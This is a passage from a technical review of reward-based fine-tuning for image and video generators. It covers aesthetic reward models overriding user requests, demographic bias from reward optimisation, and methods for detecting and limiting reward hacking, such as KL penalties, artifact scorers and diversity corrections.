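The researchers first trained the generator on about 314,000 clips in the ordinary way, then ran 200 rounds of reward training with about 3,200 of those clips.

| Task | Measure | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to video | Position error | 0.0395 | 0.0293 |
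| Text to video | Rotation error | 0.651 | 0.514 |
| Text to video | HPSv3 score of frames | 5.30 | 5.91 |
| Image to video | Position error | 0.0337 | 0.0286 |
| Image to video | Rotation error | 0.561 | 0.469 |
| Image to video | HPSv3 score of frames | 5.02 | 4.87 |

Camera errors fell by 15% to 26%, while visual quality rose in one task and fell slightly in the other. Like the reward, the evaluation estimates the camera path with a 3D reconstruction model, so it misses some of the same errors.

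Reward training can reduce or increase position error, depending on how the checker defines an error. In a test on 100 clips, comparing movement within segments reduced the position error from 0.0280 before reward training to 0.0238. Comparing absolute values for either movement or rotation instead raised it to about 0.029. Biases from the training data also remained after reward training. In one published failure, the user's path goes forward and to the right, but the camera moves straight ahead, as it does in most of the training clips.

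A camera reward can also steer a generator without training it. *PartiCam* (2026) keeps many partly generated videos in progress and steers them with rewards for the camera path, smoothness and appearance. This requires extra computation for every video.

Preserving a subject's identity and editing by instruction are harder to reward, because matching the user's image is only part of the request. An exact copy of a reference portrait would earn a perfect identity score, even if the user had asked for the same person on a bicycle. An unedited photograph would preserve everything the user wanted to keep, so a usable reward must also check for the requested change. Li, Han and colleagues propose extending their program checks to editing, but have tested the checks only on images generated from text.

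### How much of this needs human preferences

Researchers have used Flow-GRPO to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on both kinds of reward, which allows a rough comparison. Savani and colleagues' run with PickScore raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.68. Training on the coloured shapes, with no human judgements in the reward, raised it from 0.62 to 0.73, about twice the gain. Neither run trained on GenEval, so the overlap problem doesn't arise, though the two teams may have trained for different lengths of time. On FLUX, a stronger generator, training on HPSv2.1 alone lowered the GenEval score.

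Rewards that check prompt compliance seem to improve preference scores more than aesthetic rewards improve compliance. Training on coloured shapes raised the average HPSv3 score from 7.69 to 8.28, and Flow-GRPO's composition reward, used with the KL penalty, raised the ImageReward score from 0.87 to 1.03. This makes sense if people dislike pictures that don't match the request.

Most of the measured gain in counts, positions, spelling, depth and camera movement needs no preference data. In many cases it still depends on people who labelled the images used to train the segmentation models. But they marked what a picture contained, which is easier to verify than which picture they liked.

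Preferences are needed when the user leaves a choice open. A program can check whether a shot follows a camera path that the director supplied, but finding a suitable path for the director requires a judgement about how the shot will look. *VERTIGO* (2026) applies preference training to finding suitable paths. A camera path is a list of positions and angles, so a method of this kind must connect each path to images before a vision-language model can judge it.

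## When the reward overrides the request

Preferences help with choices that the user leaves open, but they cause problems when the user has made a choice that most people wouldn't.

Suppose a musician wants an album cover and asks for "a blurred, dark photograph of an empty fairground". The generator makes two pictures, and the reward for each combines a score for matching the prompt with a score for beauty.

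| Output | Match | Beauty | Total if beauty has 30% of the weight | Total if beauty has 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: blurred and dark | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| B: sharp and well lit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

If beauty has weight w, A's total score is 0.9 − 0.6w and B's is 0.5 + 0.4w, so B scores higher when beauty has more than 40% of the weight.

A developer could easily set the weight on beauty too high without noticing. If a user asks for a sharp, sunny fairground, the same picture usually scores highest on both prompt match and beauty, so changing the weight doesn't change the ranking. The weight matters only when a user asks for something unpopular, and GenEval's prompts, which cover objects, counts, colours and positions, include no such requests.

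With group-relative advantages, a beauty weight that is slightly too high does as much harm as one that is far too high. In a group with equal numbers of A and B, every B gets an advantage of +1 and every A gets −1, whether beauty has 41% of the weight or 90%.

### 300 requests for unattractive pictures

*Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests real reward models and generators to see how often the reward overrides the request. This position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML grew out of a 2025 preprint, *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*.

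*Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* took 300 captions of everyday photographs and randomly chose two to four of VisionReward's dimensions for each, such as brightness, clarity or emotion. A language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then added the labelling guide's descriptions of a bad rating to the caption. One example on the project page describes a man at a table of drink cups, small and at the edge of an eerie, lonely scene.

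Each of ten generators made two images per caption, one from the original caption and one from an altered prompt. The researchers used Qwen3-VL-235B to pick the image that better fitted the altered prompt, and dropped ties. They then checked whether each reward model, given the altered prompt, scored the picked image higher than the other.

| Scorer | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 0.965 | 0.888 |
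| CLIP (no preference training) | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.853 | – |
| PickScore | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| HPS (first version) | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| MPS | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 0.381 | 0.385 |

AUROC is the chance that a scorer rates the requested image higher, relative to the other image, in a pair where the requested image is the right answer than in a pair where it is the wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, so HPSv3 does worse than guessing on both measures.

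Accuracy falls with each newer version of HPS in the table, although HPSv3 predicts ordinary preferences better than HPSv2. The labelling instructions may partly explain the drop, since HPSv3's annotators were told not to judge images solely by how well they matched the prompt.

### Were the prompts too hard?

The altered prompts are long and strange, so a small scoring network might fail to interpret them. BLIP and CLIP are a good test of this explanation because ImageReward started from BLIP, while PickScore, MPS and the first two generations of HPS started from CLIP. If the prompts were too hard for such networks, BLIP and CLIP should have failed too.

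They got the two highest scores. ImageReward is 20 points less accurate than BLIP, and HPSv2.1 is 35 points less accurate than CLIP. The most likely cause is the preference training, which taught the reward models to give more weight to what people generally like.

BLIP can often succeed without a deep understanding of the prompts, just by detecting that "blurred" and "dark" describe one image better than the other. But a scorer that can't do even this would be useless for training a generator to follow such requests.

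The comparison also doesn't cover HPSv3, which was built on a much larger vision-language model. Guo and colleagues didn't test that model without preference training, but in Su and colleagues' caption-swapping tests, a closely related model without preference training did much better than HPSv3.

### How reliable are the answers?

Guo and colleagues took the correct answers from a language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, and compared them with human judgements. Eighteen people labelled 40 examples between them, and the model agreed with their averaged answers 92.3% of the time, excluding ties. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80. This is reassuring, but the sample was small and the researchers had removed images that might upset people, so the check gives little evidence about the darkest requests.

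GPT-5-Chat agreed with Qwen3-VL-235B on 85.3% of pairs, partly because its ties counted as votes for the plain image. PickScore's accuracy is almost the same, so it does about as well on this measure as a strong general-purpose model.

The answers are also very lopsided. The paper gives an F1 score for each scorer, which combines with accuracy to show how often the requested image was the right answer:

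F1 = 2 × (share of pairs where the scorer rightly chose the requested image) / (2 × that share + share of errors)

CLIP's accuracy of 0.913 and F1 of 0.954 imply that it correctly chose the requested image in about 90% of all pairs, so the requested image must be the correct answer at least that often. A rule that always chose the requested image would therefore have an accuracy of about 0.9, higher than that of every preference-trained reward model in the table.

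PickScore's 0.851 should be compared with that figure rather than with 0.5. HPSv3 looks even worse, because it scored the plain image higher in about 60% of the pairs where the requested image was right.

BLIP's figures are slightly inconsistent. With these answers, an accuracy of 0.965 should give an F1 of about 0.98, but the paper reports 0.972. One of the figures may be wrong, or BLIP's may come from a different set of pairs. CLIP's figures are consistent and support the same argument about difficulty.

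### What tuning did to the generators

To see how far each generator moved away from conventional beauty on request, the researchers scored both images with HPSv3 using the plain caption. If a generator makes a picture dark and blurry when asked, its score should drop sharply. (Guo and colleagues report the last two columns below, and adding them gives the score for the plain image.)

| Generator | Plain image | Requested image | Drop |
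|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux (FLUX tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP) | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux (FLUX tuned to follow prompts) | 13.0 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | 11.5 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| SDXL | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Playground v2.5 (an aesthetically tuned relative of SDXL) | 11.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
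| Flux Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

Tuning FLUX on HPSv2.1 and CLIP raised the score of its plain images by 1.7 points and that of images the user had asked not to be conventionally attractive by 3.7. Tuning Stable Diffusion on PickScore raised the same scores by 1.7 and 4.1. Both models' pictures gained more than twice as much conventional attractiveness when the user had asked for the opposite. Part of the difference may arise because the plain images already scored highly and had less room to improve.

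The researchers also counted a success whenever Qwen3-VL-235B judged that the requested image fitted the altered prompt better than the plain image did. DanceFlux succeeded on only about 36% of prompts. Yet the same pair of rewards raised FLUX's GenEval score in the DanceGRPO experiments, so a developer who checked only GenEval would conclude that the tuning had improved prompt compliance.

The evidence against PickScore is weaker. A one-sided test found no sign that tuning on PickScore lowered the success rate (p = 0.57), but the drop in HPSv3 score shrank by almost half. Both results are possible because even a tiny advantage over the plain image counts as a success. A tuned model can pass by making the picture slightly darker, even if the user wanted it much darker.

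HPSv3 may also exaggerate the change, since its training data included choices from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore. As a second measure, Guo and colleagues trained a judge to rate images on VisionReward's dimensions without seeing the prompt. On that measure, the drop in quality shrank by 14% with PickScore and by 38% with DanceFlux. The reward clearly overrode the request in DanceFlux, but tuning on PickScore probably had a much smaller effect.

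Playground shows no loss by this measure. Its score drops slightly more than SDXL's when the prompt asks for unattractive traits. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the low quality of SDXL's plain images, which leaves SDXL's score less room to drop.

Tuning for prompt compliance made little difference. The user wanted worse images, and the second judge rated the GenEval-tuned model's requested images slightly lower than the base model's (8.11 against 8.33), but its HPSv3 score dropped slightly less. GenEval's checker doesn't reward the generator for learning to produce gloom or clashing colours.

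### Angry faces, blurry photographs and Matisse

Guo and colleagues' test of emotions avoids the objection that blur and distortion are just defects, because anger in a portrait is not a technical flaw. Their conference poster describes editing the same face into different emotions and checking whether reward models could pick out the negative emotion that the prompt asked for.

| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
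|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| HPSv2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HPSv3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 gave the happy face a higher score 81% of the time. This is probably the study's most convincing evidence about reward models, because the pictures show the same person and, if the edit worked, we know which one fits the prompt.

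Generators tuned on such scores show a similar bias. In Guo and colleagues' emotion test, DanceFlux scored 0.27 on angry faces, compared with 0.51 for FLUX.1-dev. On happy faces it scored higher than FLUX.1-dev, 0.61 against 0.50, so it hasn't become worse at drawing expressions in general.

The researchers also collected 2,928 real photographs that use blur, darkness or distortion as an artistic choice. HPSv3 scored clean substitutes an average of 5.90 points higher than the photographs. The standard deviation of HPSv3's scores for Nano Banana's plain images is about 3 points.

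Paintings also score poorly. HPSv3 gave Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, even with a prompt that asked for Fauvism, the style it helped to found. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, compared with an average of 12.1 for Nano Banana's plain images. The researchers also scored about 10,000 artworks, and some reward models ranked them below pictures from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

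Reward models may score paintings poorly because they learn mostly from photographs and AI-generated images. Guo and colleagues accept this but argue that the cause makes no difference to the user, since tuning discourages any style that scores badly. That seems right, although the cause does affect the remedy. Adding paintings to the training data might fix low scores for Fauvist images, but it wouldn't remove a preference for happy faces.

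Another of the poster's results is less persuasive. The researchers gave DanceFlux and Flux Krea the same prompts for socially critical images, on subjects such as war, pollution and censorship. They report that DanceFlux produced more sanitised pictures and that HPSv3 scored them higher in all 20 pairs. But DanceFlux was tuned on HPSv2.1, an earlier version of the same scorer, so we would expect HPSv3 to favour its pictures even if both generators had conveyed the criticism equally well.

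The workshop paper *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* extends the argument to art history. It argues that a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting. New movements often begin with work that current taste rejects, so training on current taste would suppress them.

When a user asks for a picture in an unpopular style, the reward model only has to measure whether the picture matches the request. It doesn't have to predict whether the style will become influential. Most rejected paintings did not start a movement, and no scorer could have reliably picked out the ones that would.

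### The case for attractive defaults

Most people who ask for a picture of a house in a forest want it to look good, but few specify sharp focus or pleasant light. A generator that didn't produce these by default would disappoint them. Developers also have good reason to train against many of the traits in the study.

Guo and colleagues answer that only "clarity" could count as a technical flaw and that everything else they tested is a stylistic choice, but their prompts make this hard to accept. The *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* project page includes prompts for human figures with deformed limbs, corrupted aircraft panels and digital artefacts. Developers have spent years trying to remove these faults, and most labellers would be right to mark them down in an ordinary picture.

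Still, calling something a flaw doesn't settle whether a generator should produce it on request. The paper compares image generators with photo-editing software. People would find it absurd if an editing program refused to blur a picture because most customers prefer sharp ones. The paper also argues that developers shouldn't sacrifice a minority of users to improve the average result.

Their strongest reply is that a generator can make attractive pictures by default and unattractive ones when asked, so developers don't have to choose. Nano Banana comes close to this. Its images score about the same as FLUX.1-dev's on ordinary prompts, but its scores drop roughly three times as much when the prompt asks for an unattractive image. Google hasn't released the model's weights, so outsiders can't tell which part of its training or design makes this possible.

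Safety is a separate argument for tuning towards pleasant pictures. Guo and colleagues accept that developers should prevent incitement and other real harms, but object to treating gloomy or grotesque pictures as unsafe. They also describe the bias as a form of censorship that protects companies' reputations. Their experiments don't test that claim, and a developer with no such motive could get the same results by training on ordinary preference votes.

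### Whose taste to average

Krea, the company behind Flux Krea, used preference tuning but rejected the idea of a universal taste. It wanted to avoid the "AI look", which *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur. Krea's team argued that popular aesthetic scorers have systematic biases, and that averaging different people's preferences produces a compromise that satisfies nobody.

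Suppose half of the labellers prefer a skin finish of 2 on a ten-point scale from matte to glossy, and the other half prefer 8. If each person's enjoyment falls with the square of the distance from their favourite, average enjoyment is highest at 5, which is nobody's favourite. A team that tunes towards 2 will please half of its users and can leave the rest to another model.

Krea tuned Flux Krea to its own team's taste. When asked to depart from conventional beauty, the model did so more than any other FLUX model in the study by Guo and colleagues, with a drop of 4.4 points compared with 3.2 for FLUX.1-dev.

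The reason may be the starting model rather than the narrower taste. Krea started from a raw version of FLUX without the usual aesthetic tuning, which FLUX.1-dev probably had. Guo and colleagues mention both explanations but did not test the raw model, which would be necessary to tell them apart.

Avoiding the average doesn't seem to have made the model unpopular. Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX, reports in its announcement, *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, that people rated the model about as highly as the closed model FLUX1.1 pro. This is a company's claim about a model it helped to release, but it suggests that a distinctive style can still have broad appeal.

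### When the prompt doesn't say who is in the picture

Optimizing for a reward can also change things the user never mentioned. Abdel Magid and colleagues studied how adjusting the starting noise to raise a reward score affects the people in an image. They used three generators that make an image in a single step, and adjusted the noise 100 times for each image.

In one experiment, the prompts specified a person's gender, and sometimes their race and an activity, such as riding a bike. After the program raised the PickScore reward, the share of images that an automatic classifier flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The published examples include undressing and sexualised poses, neither of which was in the prompts. A user who wanted a picture of a woman eating a pizza would reasonably see this as a failure of control.

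The other experiment, which produced the results for Black subjects described earlier, used prompts that gave only an occupation. The researchers searched for starting noise that made the generator draw a person of a particular race and gender, such as an Asian woman working as a doctor. They then adjusted the noise to raise the reward, and used a CLIP-based classifier to label the person's apparent race and gender before and after the adjustment.

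| Reward | Images of non-White people that became images of White people |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Pictures of White people nearly always remained pictures of White people. Apparent gender also changed, and when ImageReward supplied the score, more than 39% of the images of women became images of men.

The direction of the reward mattered. When Abdel Magid and colleagues ran the adjustment in reverse, to lower the reward, the non-White subjects mostly remained non-White. This fits their finding that HPS and ImageReward score pictures of White people higher. If the unusual starting noise had simply been fragile, any adjustment would have sent the generator back to drawing its usual subjects. Generators do have strong defaults. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that 86.5% of the images they generated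 showed people with lighter skin tones.

The reward models also tended to score men higher for occupations that employ mostly men in the United States, and women higher for occupations that employ mostly women. They still scored men higher for a substantial number of mostly female occupations, but they did not score women higher for mostly male ones.

These changes came from adjusting the noise for one image at a time while the generators' weights stayed fixed. The researchers did not test fine-tuning, so the percentages can't be applied to tuned models. The direction of the bias could well carry over, though, because fine-tuning would raise the same scores. Suppose a base model draws White and Black doctors equally often, and a reward model scores the White doctors 0.5 points higher. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the ideal tuned model would draw White doctors 73% of the time. Every picture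 would still match the prompt "a photo of a doctor", so a test of prompt compliance would not detect the change.

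## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

Reward hacking often becomes visible during tuning. The training score keeps rising while scores that measure something else begin to fall. Colours become oversaturated, backgrounds empty out, people gain extra limbs, and different starting noise produces nearly the same picture.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* includes a small example of scores diverging. The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP's measure of prompt match and tracked three other scores: ICT, which also measures prompt match, and HPS and HP, which predict human preference.

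| Step | CLIP (the training score) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Stopping at step 200 would have kept nearly half of the CLIP gain and barely lowered the preference scores. Over the last 100 steps, CLIP rose by only 0.7 points, while the loss on HP more than quadrupled.

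Reward hacking occurs when the training score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not improve. A drop in other scores doesn't prove reward hacking, because a generator that learns to draw plain, legible signs might score lower on aesthetics and still serve its user better.

### Four rewards on one generator

Hong and colleagues compared how different rewards fail. They tuned Janus-Pro, an open model that builds a picture piece by piece, in four runs of about 3,000 steps, each with a different reward: the object detector Grounding DINO, HPS, the two combined, and a multimodal model trained to judge how well an image matches its prompt.

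| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Detector, prompt-match judge | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours |
| Detector | Detector | Preference, aesthetics, image quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| Prompt-match judge | Prompt-match judge | Preference, aesthetics, image quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
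| HPS and detector | Both, more moderately | No clear collapse | Still oversaturated and unrealistic |

Three broader scores, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently in any run. In the HPS run, the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200, so the published curves end there.

Deformed objects appeared under all four rewards. Published examples include warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. None of the rewards reliably penalises these faults; for example, a detector can still identify a person who has three arms.

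### Can reward models see a deformity?

To test this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, and people had marked one as clean and the other as deformed. A scorer got one point for giving the clean picture the higher score and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
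| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Prompt-match judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, 0.53 is too close to 0.5 to distinguish HPS from guessing. The aesthetic score does worse than guessing, so training on it could encourage deformities.

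The detector, by contrast, usually gives both pictures in a pair the same score, and these ties give the generator nothing to learn from. When the scores differ, the clean picture gets the higher one in 46 of 59 pairs (78%).

ArtifactReward is the scorer that Hong and colleagues built to fill this gap. It asks an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the score:

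score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

The researchers improved the question without changing the model's weights. An automatic procedure tried a question on about 200 labelled pictures, collected the mistakes, had a language model rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. The paper doesn't report whether those pictures were separate from the 202 test pairs, so the accuracy of 0.80 may be too high.

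The final question includes an instruction for the scoring model to ignore "deliberate artistic styles or intentional surreal elements", but it doesn't include the user's prompt. If a picture shows a man with a bear's head, the model can't check whether the user asked for it.

### Did the tuned models become less useful?

Hong and colleagues then tested the tuned models on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. A prompt for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, for example, should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o graded each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. The table gives results for the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

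| Reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
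| HPS + detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

The results for the smaller model do not fit well with the claim that each reward improves its own score at the expense of others. Every reward in the table improved all three scores. For example, HPS alone raised consistency from 0.242 to 0.296, and the detector alone raised aesthetics from 0.379 to 0.440.

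One explanation is that the two sets of measurements test different things. The training curves come from a detector and a trained judge, while WISE uses GPT-4o on questions of general knowledge. The small base model's weakness probably matters too. As with Stable Diffusion v1.4 in the DanceGRPO experiments, making its badly drawn objects more attractive may also have made them recognisable.

Results for the larger Janus-Pro, the 7B model, support this reading. This model had less room for easy improvement, and training with HPS alone lowered its consistency and realism while raising aesthetics. On a second benchmark, training with HPS barely changed the 1B model's prompt-match score (0.506 to 0.507) but lowered the 7B model's (0.542 to 0.521). The evidence that training with HPS worsens other metrics is therefore much stronger for the 7B model than for the 1B model.

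Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every run. It lowered aesthetics mainly where HPS was part of the reward. In the small model's HPS run, the aesthetic grade fell from 0.612 to 0.547, which lost part of the gain from HPS but left the grade well above the base model's. Adding ArtifactReward to the detector raised aesthetics.

Scores on EvalAlign, a separate test of how believable the images are, also suggest that ordinary rewards do little to reduce deformities. The small base model scored 0.764, versions tuned without ArtifactReward scored 0.756 to 0.784, and versions tuned with it scored 0.876 to 0.930.

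### When different requests produce the same picture

A generator can avoid deformities and still lose most of its variety. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu et al., 2025) calls this preference mode collapse, a form of reward hacking in which the generator converges on a narrow set of high-scoring outputs, such as images that all share one glossy style or are all overexposed.

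Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety.

| Kind | What the prompts vary | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Age, ethnicity, gender and facial features | Average similarity between faces (lower is better) |
| Style | 27 art styles | How much of a collection of real paintings the outputs resemble, relative to a sample of real paintings |
| Layout | 80 kinds of object, in groups of two to five | How little the objects' positions overlap between pictures from one prompt |
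| Tone | Brightness, contrast and saturation | How widely these three values spread across the outputs |

These measures give high scores to pictures that differ, even if they don't differ in the way the user requested. If a generator made the "dimly lit" pictures bright and the "neon" pictures dull, its tonal spread could still be high. Drawing the wrong number of objects can also raise the layout score, because an extra boat has no counterpart in the other picture. DivGenBench scores therefore need to be paired with a test of whether the pictures follow the prompts.

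Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX on HPSv2.1 with several methods, including two from 2025, SRPO and their own D2-Align. For the last row, they applied D2-Align's correction within DanceGRPO.

| Model | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout spread | Tonal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX (base model) | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
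| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D2-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with correction | 0.319 | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

The two models with the highest HPSv2.1 scores were the least varied. Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of FLUX's style coverage.

People also noticed the loss. Twenty evaluators chose which model's sets of pictures best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose D2-Align 33.7% of the time, FLUX 26.7%, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

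In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) measure variety more simply, using image-comparison networks to calculate the average distance between pairs of outputs. When they tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on an aesthetic score, the back-propagation methods ReFL and DRaFT reached high scores, but variety and prompt match fell sharply.

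### Correcting the direction of the reward

D2-Align builds on the observation that HPSv2.1 gives an unnaturally glossy picture a lower score when the word "realistic" is added to the prompt. Chen and colleagues reasoned that changing the scorer's prompt could counter its bias, and they learned the change as a list of numbers instead of choosing words by hand.

HPSv2.1 turns the prompt into a vector e and compares it with a vector for the picture. D2-Align learns another vector, b, and calculates

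e₊ = e + b and e₋ = e − b, each rescaled to length 1

corrected prompt = e₋ + ω · (e₊ − e₋), with ω = 1.5

Training has two stages:

1. Keep the generator fixed and adjust b for 3,000 steps so that the base model's pictures get the highest possible corrected score.
2. Keep b fixed and tune the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps.

Experiments justify the first stage. A plausible explanation is that b raises the scores of the base model's ordinary pictures, so making them glossier increases their scores by less.

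Some of D2-Align's advantage may come from its short run. D2-Align and SRPO ran for only 20 steps, while DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO ran for 300. SRPO kept or increased the base model's variety on three of the four measures.

Adding the correction to DanceGRPO is a fairer test, since the other settings stayed the same. All four measures of variety improved, and GenEval recovered from 0.522 to 0.641, but the model lost 82% of its HPSv2.1 gain. Showing that the direction of training mattered, and not just the amount, would require comparing the corrected model with an ordinary DanceGRPO run stopped at the same HPSv2.1 score of 0.319.

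Indirect evidence suggests that the direction matters. Flow-GRPO with a combined HPSv2.1 and CLIP reward and D2-Align with HPSv2.1 alone both reached an HPSv2.1 score of 0.343, but Flow-GRPO's style coverage was 0.133, about half of D2-Align's 0.253.

In a test on 100 ordinary prompts, evaluators chose D2-Align as the best of five models 48.2% of the time. But its GenEval score was slightly lower than untuned FLUX's, so preserving variety did not fully protect the model's ability to follow prompts.

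### Staying close to the base model

The KL penalty works even if the developer doesn't know what is wrong with the reward. In the Flow-GRPO composition runs, it prevented most of the fall in image quality without lowering the final GenEval score.

Chen and colleagues object that a penalty for departing from the base model slows training and that developers must find its strength by trial and error. A strong penalty also holds back useful changes, such as learning to spell words on signs correctly when the base model nearly always misspells them.

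In *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make the restraint more selective. Their toy example uses a generator whose outputs should all lie on a circle in a 32-dimensional space. They tuned it to prefer the right half of the circle. DPO moved the outputs to the right but also pushed many of them off the circle, where there was no training data. This risk therefore remains even without a separate reward model.

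APO penalises changes more heavily in directions where the base model's noise prediction is sensitive, because those directions tend to lead away from realistic pictures. In the toy example, its outputs stayed close to the circle. The paper reports that APO had an average win rate above 60% against other preference-tuning methods on real image generators.

Kang and colleagues combine a KL penalty with the reward's gradient. Their method estimates the finished picture from a partly denoised one and follows the gradient through a single denoising step. It also gives less weight to early steps, where the estimate is less reliable. They report high rewards with less loss of variety, but the method needs an extra network for the estimates and a store of past samples.

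Early stopping takes less compute. The developer saves checkpoints and chooses one from before the damage begins. That point is hard to recognise because the training score can keep rising after outside ratings have peaked, as it did with DiT-Reward. Stopping early also loses any useful gains that would have come later, and it was no substitute for the KL penalty in the Flow-GRPO runs.

### Combining rewards

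A second reward can help when it measures something the first does not. For the larger Janus-Pro, HPS and the detector together raised WISE consistency to 0.478, compared with 0.416 for HPS alone and 0.445 for the detector alone. Oversaturation and deformities remained, since neither reward reliably penalised them. ArtifactReward worked better against deformities because it measures them.

The result also depends on how the developer combines the reward scores. Xue and colleagues reported that adding CLIP to HPSv2.1 raised FLUX's GenEval score to 0.687. When Chen and colleagues ran DanceGRPO with the same two rewards, they got 0.581, below the base model's 0.663. The CLIP score also fell, from 0.315 to 0.286, although it was part of the reward. Chen and colleagues describe the method as sensitive to its weights and thresholds, which is consistent with the gap between the two studies.

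### Counting wins instead of points

Pref-GRPO rewards each picture by the share of comparisons it wins against the others in its group, which limits what a picture can gain from an inflated score. Suppose four pictures score 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.60, and the last scores high only because of a flaw in the scorer. It wins all three of its comparisons, but it would get the same reward with a score of 0.33.

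| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Advantage from scores | −0.66 | −0.58 | −0.50 | 1.73 |
| Share of wins | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Advantage from wins | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

Only the flawed picture has a positive advantage with ordinary scores, but using wins instead makes that advantage smaller and gives the third picture a positive advantage too.

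However, if the judge consistently prefers a flaw such as glossy skin, pictures with that flaw will still win, and counting wins will steer the generator towards it. Kim and Sim (2026) make a similar objection in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, that win rates change the statistics of the reward but leave the reward model's underlying weaknesses in place.

### Flattening the reward

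Kim and Sim compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to a picture makes a classifier mislabel it. A reward model can be similarly vulnerable, for example to the faint textures that back-propagation easily finds.

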